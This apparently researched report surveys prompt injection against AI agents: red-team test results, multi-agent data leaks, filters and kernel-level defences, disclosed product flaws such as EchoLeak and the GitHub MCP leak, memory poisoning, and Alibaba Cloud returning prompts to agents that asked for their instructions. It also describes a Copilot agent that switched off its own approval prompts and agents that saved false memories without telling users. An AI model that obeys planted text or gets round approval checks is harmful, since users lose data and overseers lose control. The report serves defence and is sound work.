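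Anthropic argues that these tests make things too easy for the attacker. Shade practises on the same scenarios Gray Swan later tests it on, with 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise the risk of getting caught. But anyone can buy access to a widely sold agent and practise on a copy with invented files. Such an attacker has less information about the scenario than Shade does, but far more about the model than someone who wrote a fixed list of attacks before its release. A serious attacker's success rate probably lies between the fixed and the trained results, which is a very wide range in the programming tests.

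In the earlier programming test, Gray Swan trained the attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the newest. This makes the attacker weaker than it looks, since a new model can score well because the attacker was never trained against it.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the kind of work it is doing, and the riskiest kind differs from model to model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a programming test, but when it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Opus 5, tested against the stronger Shade, was weakest at programming. A test of an agent that writes code is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model will resist planted text when it reads a web page for an office manager.

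The model named in a test may not be the one that answers. Anthropic's products contain classifiers, programs that look for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. When one blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 56.87% of the time. Every success came through the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a safeguard against dangerous users had exposed ordinary users to strangers' instructions. Opus 4.8 had handled about 64% of the requests, which implies that it obeyed the planted text in almost nine out of ten of those.

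Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the requests itself and never obeyed the attacker. But the classifier had let those requests through, so their attacks may have been milder than the rest. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 could also do better.

Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier system cards were labelled as tests without reasoning, even though a changed default setting had given the model time to reason. With the setting corrected, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the stronger Shade in 40.30% of programming attempts without reasoning and 19.47% with it. Opus 5, by contrast, did slightly better without reasoning. Anyone comparing this year's cards with last year's has to allow for such differences.

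Most published tests change several of these things at once, which makes it hard to say why two results differ. Based on a study of 14 models, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) recommends using attacks that adapt and isolating one variable at a time.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

Rates for a single attempt can look reassuring even when the agent is easy to defeat. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. The attacker fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

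$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and 100 attempts, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, the same as in the earlier example of 500 attempts at 0.2% each. When $p$ is small, the chance depends almost entirely on the product $np$, which is 1 in both cases. Halving the success rate therefore helps the owner little if the attacker can send twice as many messages.

Researchers can compare the formula's predictions with measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one series of results, from a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks. The other rows below come from VentureBeat's figures and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1.

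| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, programming, earlier Shade, with filter | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% |
| Sonnet 5, programming, earlier Shade, no filter | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

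The formula overstates the danger in every row, because attempts are not independent. If an agent always obeys the planted text in one scenario out of a hundred and never does in the other ninety-nine, the average success rate is 1%. After a hundred attempts at each scenario, the attack has still succeeded in only 1% of scenarios, while the formula predicts 63%. Real scenarios also differ in difficulty, though less extremely.

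There is an exact version. Let $p_i$ be the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Then the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

When scenarios differ in difficulty, $p_i$ falls with repeated failures, because a long run of them suggests that the scenario is hard. For Opus 4.5, the chance was 4.7% on the first attempt, and the measured totals imply an average of about 0.65% per attempt between the eleventh and the hundredth. An attacker who learns from each failure raises $p_i$. In these tests, the differences between scenarios had a larger effect than the learning, but an attacker with more time or skill might reverse that.

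Anthropic points out that an attacker can also repeat an attack by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes, without choosing a victim. If the email has a 1% chance of working on each agent, it will work on ten of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the number will almost certainly be near ten. But the thousand agents may run the same model with the same settings, and then they may nearly all resist or nearly all obey. That makes it less likely that anyone loses data, but more likely that very many people do if anyone does.

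### Data leaks through teams of agents

The tests so far have each involved a single agent. Companies also connect several, with one, the orchestrator, dividing a user's request and passing the parts to specialists. Dividing the work might help, because no single specialist needs every power. Naik and colleagues, most of them at Oxford University and the rest at Toyota Motor Europe, tested this.

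The simulated company had an orchestrator, an agent that searched a staff database, and another that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one that held employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table. If anyone else asked, the database agent could not see that the table existed, so no wording of the request could extract the numbers.

The attacker had no such privileges, but could place text in the public table. The text did nothing until a privileged user asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent then read the planted text with that user's access. In a successful attack, it fetched the private numbers and passed them to the orchestrator, which had the email agent send them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, because it checked the privileges of the user asking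 the question, and that user was allowed to see the data.

Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times, with ten attacks, two versions of each, five questions and three sizes of database. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them once in 500 questions in one setting and never in the other five, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. All five models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The system's design is still in use, so the results about it are more lasting.

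An attacker needed hardly any inside knowledge. Attacks that relied on knowing how the database was laid out worked only modestly more often than those that did not. A larger database did not protect the data.

The researchers also found that a team of agents could leak data even when its orchestrator was a safe model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini for the other agents, the team leaked the data about once in every 6 to 16 questions. With the roles reversed, it leaked nothing in four of six settings, and at most once in 84 questions in the other two. The orchestrator saw only what the database agent told it, so it could not recognise the planted text. The choice of model apparently matters more for the agent that first reads the outsider's text than for the orchestrator.

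Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on how the attacker tried to steal the data. In a variation without an email agent, the attacker tried to have the private numbers copied into the public table, where anyone could read them. Under an orchestrator, Sonnet 4 copied them once in 78 to 500 questions. The researchers suggest that its training may have taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses, but they did not test this.

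Attacks that stole no data could still make the agent's answers less accurate. Without planted text, o4-mini answered every ordinary question correctly, but with it, accuracy fell to between 76% and 91%. Wrong answers may alert somebody, whereas a leak that comes with a correct answer gives the user no reason to look further.

Naik and colleagues calculate that even a rate of one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, that every question brings up the planted text, and that everyone who asks has access to the private data. In most companies fewer people have such access, so the leak would take longer. The calculation still shows why a 0.2% rate shouldn't be treated as zero. The attacker doesn't have to send a second message, because staff repeat the attempt whenever they ask a question that brings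 up the planted text.

### Training and filters

Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes this problem, and Anthropic gives it as its reason for using trained attackers. A measured protection rate therefore means little without knowing whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

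Training the model to ignore planted text is the least disruptive defence for the owner, because nothing else about the agent has to change and, as He and colleagues found, it stays nearly as useful. But training requires access to the model's internals, and most companies rent their model from a developer, so they can only choose a more resistant one. A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant. Against the stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 with reasoning time obeyed planted text far less often than Opus 5.

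Filters are easier to add. Anthropic's products use what the company calls prompt injection probes, which examine the results of each tool call before the model acts on them. This is what they did against the stronger Shade, with reasoning time switched on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without and with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
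| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87%, 34.09% | 40 of 40, 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93%, 18.21% | 40 of 40, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 15.76% | 36 of 40, 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the filter stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still broke every scenario within 200 attempts. A filter like this is worth having against someone who sends one email and moves on. It does much less against someone who keeps trying, unless a person reviews the blocked attempts and investigates before the attacker gets through.

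The benefit also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer, safeguards cut the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. When Fable 5.1 did similar work, the attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts with the filter and twice without it. A filter that looks for instructions may also miss planted false data, as happened in Choi and colleagues' tests.

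Anthropic's fullest protection, called auto mode, adds a second classifier that examines what the agent is about to do. An attack then has to get past both the check on incoming text and the check on outgoing actions. If each check missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred, but their mistakes may well be related. A forged request for a routine action could pass both checks, because neither the text nor the action would look odd.

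In the web browsing test, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 in 1,100 to none, and on Fable 5 from 6.04% of attempts to a single success. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 1,100 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. But the test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and if all ten tend to succeed or fail together, attacks could still work in up to about 3% of scenarios. The test also used a fixed set of attacks that testers had developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and that nobody had adapted to auto mode. In the tests with trained attackers, Anthropic measured the filter without the second classifier, so those results do not establish how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

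### Limits on what the agent can do

Training and filters are meant to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions. Restricted designs such as CaMeL limit the damage when it follows them anyway. However, the strict mode that stopped every data injection also cut the number of tasks completed by more than half. Developers would also have to rebuild an existing agent to use CaMeL, because it replaces the usual way an agent calls its tools.

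Kashyap and colleagues, at Virginia Tech and North Carolina State University, designed Argus as a defence that a company could add to an agent it already has. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. An agent that obeys planted text has to do the same, however the text is worded.

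Argus records what the user asked for, then checks the agent's requests to the kernel against that task. It uses fixed rules for common cases and an analysis of meaning for harder ones. For example, a user might ask a programming agent to repair a test, and a planted comment might lead the agent to try to send a password file to an unknown address. Argus stops the program before it sends the file, tells the agent what it blocked, and lets the agent continue the repair. If the agent keeps breaking the limits, Argus ends the session.

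Kashyap and colleagues tested the Argus defence with two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on nine kinds of attack that included stealing passwords and running hostile commands. Argus succeeded against 61.1% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, with an average of 74.1%. The agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks.

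Argus lost far fewer tasks than CaMeL's strict mode but also protected less. The two results come from different tests with different attacks, so a buyer can't use them to work out exactly how much security is gained for each task lost. They do show that a limit outside the model can also fail. Argus has to judge whether an action fits the user's request, and that judgement can be wrong even when no planted text can stop the kernel from enforcing it.

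Argus also protects only part of what many agents do, because it runs on Linux and watches programs on the agent's own machine. Many office assistants send email through a remote service that they are supposed to use. At the kernel level, an email that sends the price calculations to a stranger may look much like an email to a customer. The owner would need to set a limit inside the mail service, such as a list of permitted recipients.

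### Asking the user

An agent can also ask a person for approval before it takes a risky step, but this protects the owner only as well as that person can judge the request. The office manager will probably refuse if she sees that her assistant is about to email the price calculations to an address she doesn't know. But if the stranger's message has led the assistant to treat the address as the firm's accountant's, it may describe the step to her that way, much as the programming agents in Choi and colleagues' tests did with their users.

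An agent that asks a person to approve each of the hundreds of tool calls in a job also takes up most of the time it was supposed to save, and a person who has approved ninety harmless steps may not read the next one closely. Developers who limit the requests to dangerous steps again need rules and classifiers to identify those steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now defaults to auto mode, in which a classifier decides which tool calls to block.

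The agent must also be unable to switch off the approval prompt. Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which planted text led the agent to change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking. A user who relied on giving approval would have had no further chance to refuse. A limit in the operating system would still have applied, because the agent could not change it.

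## Disclosed flaws in assistants that read private data

The controlled tests mostly used imitation mailboxes and invented records. Researchers have also made commercial assistants leak private data, usually from accounts they had set up for the purpose. They report the flaw to the vendor, and someone publishes an account after the vendor responds. Unlike a success rate, these case reports show how an attack proceeds through a real product.

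### EchoLeak and other attacks by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and other Microsoft services. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the material that person is allowed to read and puts the most relevant passages into the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can email the employee can therefore add text that Copilot might retrieve.

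In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak private data. Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak.

The attacker's email did nothing until Copilot retrieved it while answering a question. The planted text was then in Copilot's context alongside the employee's private material. It led Copilot to put some of that material into a web address, and a request to that address sent the data to the attacker. The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, which could include information from any of the user's connected Microsoft 365 services, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

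Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI product. The employee had to use Copilot, but didn't have to open the email or click a link. Copilot's default settings left users exposed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products, in which the victim clicks a link containing the stolen data. Greshake and colleagues had described data theft through an email assistant, with no human involved, two years earlier.

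*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack had to get past several of Copilot's defences in turn, including a classifier for planted instructions and a step that removes links. Copilot's permission system did not stop the attack because the agent was working for someone entitled to the data, as in Naik and colleagues' tests. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C cites a similar rule, that a model reading a stranger's text should have only a stranger's privileges.

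Microsoft designated the flaw CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. In its advisory, Microsoft described the problem as "AI command injection" that could disclose information over a network. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, not how many attackers tried. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so it was no longer a danger by the time a security team could look up the CVE entry.

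Copilot still has to read outside email and its users' files to do its job, so the fix can only have blocked a way for data to leave or made the model less likely to follow planted instructions. Either would stop EchoLeak, but a new attack could use another route.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers and that no user data had been taken. The company runs the service, so it was in the best position to know, but it also had the most to lose from reporting a breach. Customers could not easily have checked the claim themselves.

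Superhuman, an email application with a built-in assistant, had a similar flaw. Willison (2026) reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, text planted in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical correspondence, to the attacker's web form. PromptArmor, which disclosed the flaw, has also reported data leaks from assistants that read business records, including Slack AI and Notion AI.

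### A public ticket that led to private code

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug or ask for a change. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how one such issue caused an agent to access the same owner's private repositories.

Researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, then filed an issue on the game containing text meant for the agent. When the account's owner asked Claude to look at the open issues, Claude read the planted text, fetched data from the private repositories and copied it into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the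 public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for permission before each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the theft. The researchers write that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they give no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as their suspicion.

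Nobody had tampered with any of the tools. According to Invariant Labs, GitHub could not fix the flaw alone because it wasn't in the code of GitHub's server, and any agent connected in the same way was exposed, whatever its model. The researchers described their planted text as relatively simple. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 4 Opus several times, and a current model might ignore the same text. But giving one agent access to both public issues and private code still creates the same vulnerability.

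### Browser agents

An AI browser has an assistant that can read pages, fill in forms and click on the user's behalf. The user is often already signed in to mail, files and work accounts, so the assistant is too. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and that the victim never had to click anything.

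One email led Claude in Chrome to extract data from Gmail, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise the user's Slack and Claude accounts, according to CTech. A calendar invitation in Comet gave the researchers access to local files, credentials and the user's password manager account. Atlas had resisted the false data in Choi and colleagues' tests, so a browser can resist one form of planted text and still be vulnerable to another.

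PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that asking for the user's approval did not reliably stop every attack. Zenity had reported individual flaws to the vendors, and its research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Text planted in a web page can have similar effects. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that in June another security company, LayerX, got Atlas, Comet and other browsers to bypass their own safeguards.

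A different flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, required no planted text. The extension can run nine ready-made tasks when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. In May 2026 Manifold Security told Anthropic that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension with access to the site could fake one. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version current in July and found the check still missing.

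Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 under the default setting, which required the user to approve the task before Claude read anything. The score rose to 9.6 if the user had switched on "Act without asking", which let Claude read the accounts silently. The Hacker News describes Claude reading the data but not how an attacker would then collect it.

Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's categories, but the text that reached the model was Anthropic's own, and the model was right to follow it. The flaw was in the software around the model, which treated an attacker's click as the user's. It was the same whichever Claude model the user chose, and training models to resist planted text would not remove it. The case probably shouldn't be counted as a prompt injection, but it is relevant to deciding whether to connect a browser agent to a mailbox.

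### False memories

Many personal agents keep notes between conversations about details such as their users' contacts and habits. An attacker who can add to those notes through a message can affect later conversations unrelated to that message.

*Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how researchers connected a test inbox to an agent and sent it emails from their own account. The emails passed ordinary spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) reports on GhostWriter, a memory attack from the same month that could influence an agent's later answers and autonomous actions.

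*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) measured how often such an attack succeeds, counting it as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it. The researchers tested 56 cases with one email each, in isolated software with invented users. The agents were OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software, running Sonnet 4.6.

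| What the agent was doing | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code agent with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mail in the background | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| Summarising mail for a user | 75.0% | 48.2% |
| Summarising mail and reporting its own actions | 1.8% | 23.2% |

The last row shows the results when the user, as a simple precaution, also asked the agent what it had checked and done. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed the attack. The precaution can't help when an agent checks mail in the background and nobody reads a reply.

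These are controlled results on real agent software, and they cover an area that researchers had neglected. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey up to April 2026 measured attacks that carry over from one session to another. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* adds evidence from a commercial product, describing a group of flaws that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT. It advises teams to turn off ChatGPT's memory if they don't need it, so that planted instructions cannot persist.

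Stored memory also weakens rules that apply to one session at a time. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, limits which powers an agent may combine within a session. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves a false note from it, then works only with the firm's own files on Tuesday. Tuesday's session appears to contain no untrusted content, but the agent has loaded that note from memory. The rule still works if the owner treats as untrusted any memory that outside text could have influenced.

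### Connectors that change after approval

The Next Web groups the forged click and the memory attack with two other pieces of research from July 2026. In one, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep spent less than £75 poisoning a freely available model. Ten tainted training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole. The hostile material was in the model itself, so this was not prompt injection, and filtering what the agent read would not have caught it.

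The other was a survey of connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Slack and Dropbox. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 of them for six weeks and found that 931, or 37%, changed in some way. The rate in the title is less dramatic than it sounds, because it comes to about 6,700 changes over six weeks, or fewer than three per connector, and most connectors didn't change at all. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes.

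Still, some of the changes affect whether an agent meets Willison's conditions for data theft. During the survey, 21 connectors that could only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it, and some of the new tools could send messages to outsiders. A company might approve an assistant because it cannot send data out, and the assistant might gain that ability a month later without anyone at the company approving the change.

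Connectors also supply text that the model reads, including descriptions of when to use each tool. Vendors rewrote 1,127 of these descriptions in the six weeks. By the end of June, 283 connectors were also adding general instructions to the model's context, most of them to help the agent use the connector properly. One company, Aleph, used its connector's instructions to ask the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working on. Aleph was not attacking anyone, but a hostile connector could use the same channel. Chu describes malicious MCP servers whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions to steal data.

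### How the attacks compare

| Entry point | Product or case | What the attacker could reach | Way out | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Mail, files and other connected Microsoft data | A web address containing the data | Using Copilot |
| Email | Superhuman | Dozens of other emails | The attacker's web form | Asking for a summary |
| Email or calendar invitation | AI browsers (Zenity) | Mail, files, passwords and work accounts | Actions in the user's accounts, such as sharing a drive | No click needed |
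| Public ticket | GitHub's MCP server | Private repositories | A public pull request | Asking about open issues and allowing the tool calls |
| Forged click | Claude for Chrome (Manifold) | Gmail, latest Google document and calendar | None described | Having a hostile extension installed, and approving the task unless approval was off |
| Stored memory | Personal agents | The agent's later answers and actions | Whatever tools the agent has later | Letting the agent read mail |
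| Tool description | Connectors | Data the agent is working on | The connector's own tools | Approving the connector |

An assistant that searches files as well as mail would read text planted in a shared document in much the same way, though none of these cases began with one.

Data could often leave through a service that the organisation had good reason to trust. Superhuman let its application load images from a Google domain, where anyone can create a form that records what it receives. In the GitHub case, the data only had to move from a private repository to a public one, so blocking connections to unfamiliar websites would have had no effect. To prevent such leaks, the software has to control which accounts and repositories an agent can write to, as well as which websites it can contact.

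In several cases, the user was using the product as intended. Training employees to avoid suspicious links would not have protected someone who asked Superhuman to summarise the day's mail. Approval prompts could have helped in the GitHub and Claude for Chrome cases if the user had left them on and read them.

### What the fixes removed

Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix. The flaw was in the rule about loading images, so the fix presumably stopped attackers from extracting data that way. The assistant still has to read strangers' messages in a mailbox full of private ones, so its security depends on the application giving attackers no other way to get data out.

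In August 2025, GitHub (2025) also announced that its MCP server would scan what agents send to public repositories and block any exposed passwords or keys unless the user chose to go ahead. The company warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other private data. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the leaked data included a salary and a plan to move abroad, not passwords or keys.

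Invariant Labs recommended a broader change, limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read a public issue could not then open a private repository in the same session, so injected instructions could not make it leak data from one to the other, however they were worded. The limit would also prevent some legitimate work, such as using private code to investigate a public bug report. Invariant Labs sold software to enforce the rule, but an owner can get much of the benefit without buying anything by giving the agent an access key that covers a single repository.

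In late April 2026, LayerX found that another browser extension could send Claude for Chrome any instruction, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that an attacker could no longer write the instruction but could still choose a task from the list, because Claude for Chrome had no reliable way to tell the user from a malicious script.

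Manifold proposed a one-line change to reject fake clicks. Anthropic closed Manifold's report, saying the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix." By 14 July, eight releases after the version Manifold had first examined, The Hacker News found no fix or CVE entry. Users could turn off "Act without asking" to restore the step in which they approve access to the data, but fake clicks would still work.

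The proposed remedies for stored memory are to record where each memory came from and to ask the user before saving anything sensitive. Recording the source would let an agent give less weight to a note that came from a stranger's email. Asking the user has the same weakness as other approval prompts, since a false note may look like a harmless update.

Each of these vendors' changes made a known attack harder, but none eliminated a condition. One-repository sessions come closest, because they prevent the dangerous combination without relying on the model or a filter to detect an attack.

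### What case reports can establish

A working demonstration shows that an attack was possible in the product at the time of the test. Some demonstrations also have support from someone other than the discoverer. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak, and The Hacker News inspected the Claude for Chrome code and found both weaknesses that Manifold had reported.

It is much harder to learn from such reports how common the flaws are. Researchers choose products that are popular or look vulnerable, and they seldom publish failed attacks. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025 on prompt injection flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month he had covered ten, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. He could hardly have kept up that pace if such flaws had been rare. But the series can't show what share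 of products are vulnerable, because it leaves out any that he tested and found sound.

Demonstrations also usually lack a success rate, and an attack that worked on the first attempt can look the same on video as one that worked on the five-hundredth. The controlled tests are a better guide to how often attacks succeed, although they use artificial workplaces.

Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against these attacks. Invariant Labs ended its report by inviting readers to become customers, and Zenity announced $125 million in new investment the same week CTech reported its demonstrations. These commercial interests are a reason to be careful with words such as "critical" and claims about what a product can prevent. They are a weaker reason to doubt the demonstrations, since an assistant's vendor could easily dispute a false report.

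A patch is evidence about only one attack on one version of a product. Zenity first showed its attack on Comet in March 2026, and by August it could attack four other browsers. Academic surveys don't supply the missing evidence, because they tend to leave out the sources that report these flaws. Chu's survey covered 116 papers but mostly excluded vendors' advisories and conference talks like Zenity's.

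The reports contain little evidence of harm. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had no victims, and Invariant Labs stole data only from its own demonstration account. This is less reassuring if a theft could have gone unnoticed. The pull request in the GitHub case was public, so the owner or anyone else could have found it. A Superhuman user, however, would have seen only a summary of the day's mail.

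## Why infrastructure details and access raise the stakes

Most of the assistants in those case reports read mail and documents. Organisations also give agents to the staff who run their computers. Such an agent may see how the network is laid out, log in to a database, or restart a server. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, points out that the same injection may do little to a confined agent with narrow permissions, but could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

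### Details, credentials and the power to act

"Access to infrastructure" can mean that an agent has information about an organisation's systems, has credentials for them, or can change them, and each kind of access adds a different harm.

Infrastructure details include machine names, network layout, account names, configuration and software versions. An agent that knows these details can reveal them. The leak harms the owner only if someone uses the details in a further attack, but the owner can't take them back. A version number loses its value at the next update, while a network layout may stay the same for years.

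A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. Planted text can lead an agent with a credential to open records that nobody gave it. If the credential leaks, an attacker can log in directly and bypass the model's training, the filters and the approval prompts. The owner can cancel a stolen credential, but only if someone notices the theft and identifies which one was stolen.

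An agent that can change systems can do damage without any data leaving the organisation. It might delete files, switch off a protection or install faulty software. Willison's test for data theft doesn't cover this kind of harm.

An agent can have either infrastructure details or access without the other. A chatbot that answers staff questions from the network manual has detailed information but can't change anything, whereas an agent that can only press a restart button needs no information about the machine it restarts. Credentials usually provide details as well as access, because anyone who can log in can look around. If a credential permits changes, the agent can make them, even if its designers intended the credential only for reading.

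### What details are worth to an intruder

An intruder who knows nothing about a target has to start by finding out what is there. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack on agents that manage computer systems. The attacker starts with no inside knowledge and probes the target's public side to learn what software it runs. An agent that reveals an inventory of the target's systems spares the intruder this work. The inventory also covers internal machines that nobody can probe from outside, and reading it sets off no alarms, whereas probing might. The intruder can then use the version numbers to look up known flaws in the CVE catalogue.

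Details also make a false request more believable. A message to the help desk that names the right server, the engineer who maintains it and last week's fault will probably succeed more often than a vague one. There is less evidence that inside knowledge helps attackers deceive agents, and it made only a modest difference in Naik and colleagues' tests.

Finally, infrastructure details help an intruder choose which accounts to attack. A company may have several hundred accounts, of which perhaps three can reach the backups, and a list of accounts with their roles shows which three. The intruder still has to break into one of them, but can ignore the rest.

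### The Alibaba Cloud case

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computers and storage, turned out to be asking other people's agents for details of this kind. It offers customers a command-line tool, which they control by typing commands, and tells them that AI agents can write these commands and read the results directly.

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had an agent use the tool to look up his storage, virtual machines, databases and bills. After about an hour, on the night before 1 December, some queries stopped returning answers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's servers instead returned 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. It asked for:

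- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the developer's code
- the public IP address and, where they applied, the cloud provider, region and instance (the particular rented machine)
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's name and model
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that the text also contained a threat to refuse the request if the agent didn't comply and a promise that complying would allow further requests.

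None of these items is a password or key, but to find out which model it was running on, the agent would have had to read settings where developers sometimes also keep keys. An attacker could also have used the answers in all the ways described above, because they identify a person, the machine and project that person works on, and what the agent could do if someone misdirected it.

The developer first checked whether someone had tampered with his connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program, which found a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, and he found no extra certificate on his Mac that would have let a third party rewrite the traffic. According to 网易's *阿里云被曝CLI钓鱼提示词注入* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase, the text appeared in the response whenever a request carried the exact string that version 3.3.4 of the tool uses to identify itself, even if he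 sent the request from a different program. The text disappeared if he changed the version number or the machine type in that string. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's own servers, but they come from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that the text was its own. Its customer service said on Weibo that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, which blocked the requests and returned the prompt. The company wanted the information to tell suspicious automation from ordinary use, and said it would use the information only for security. It said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ..."

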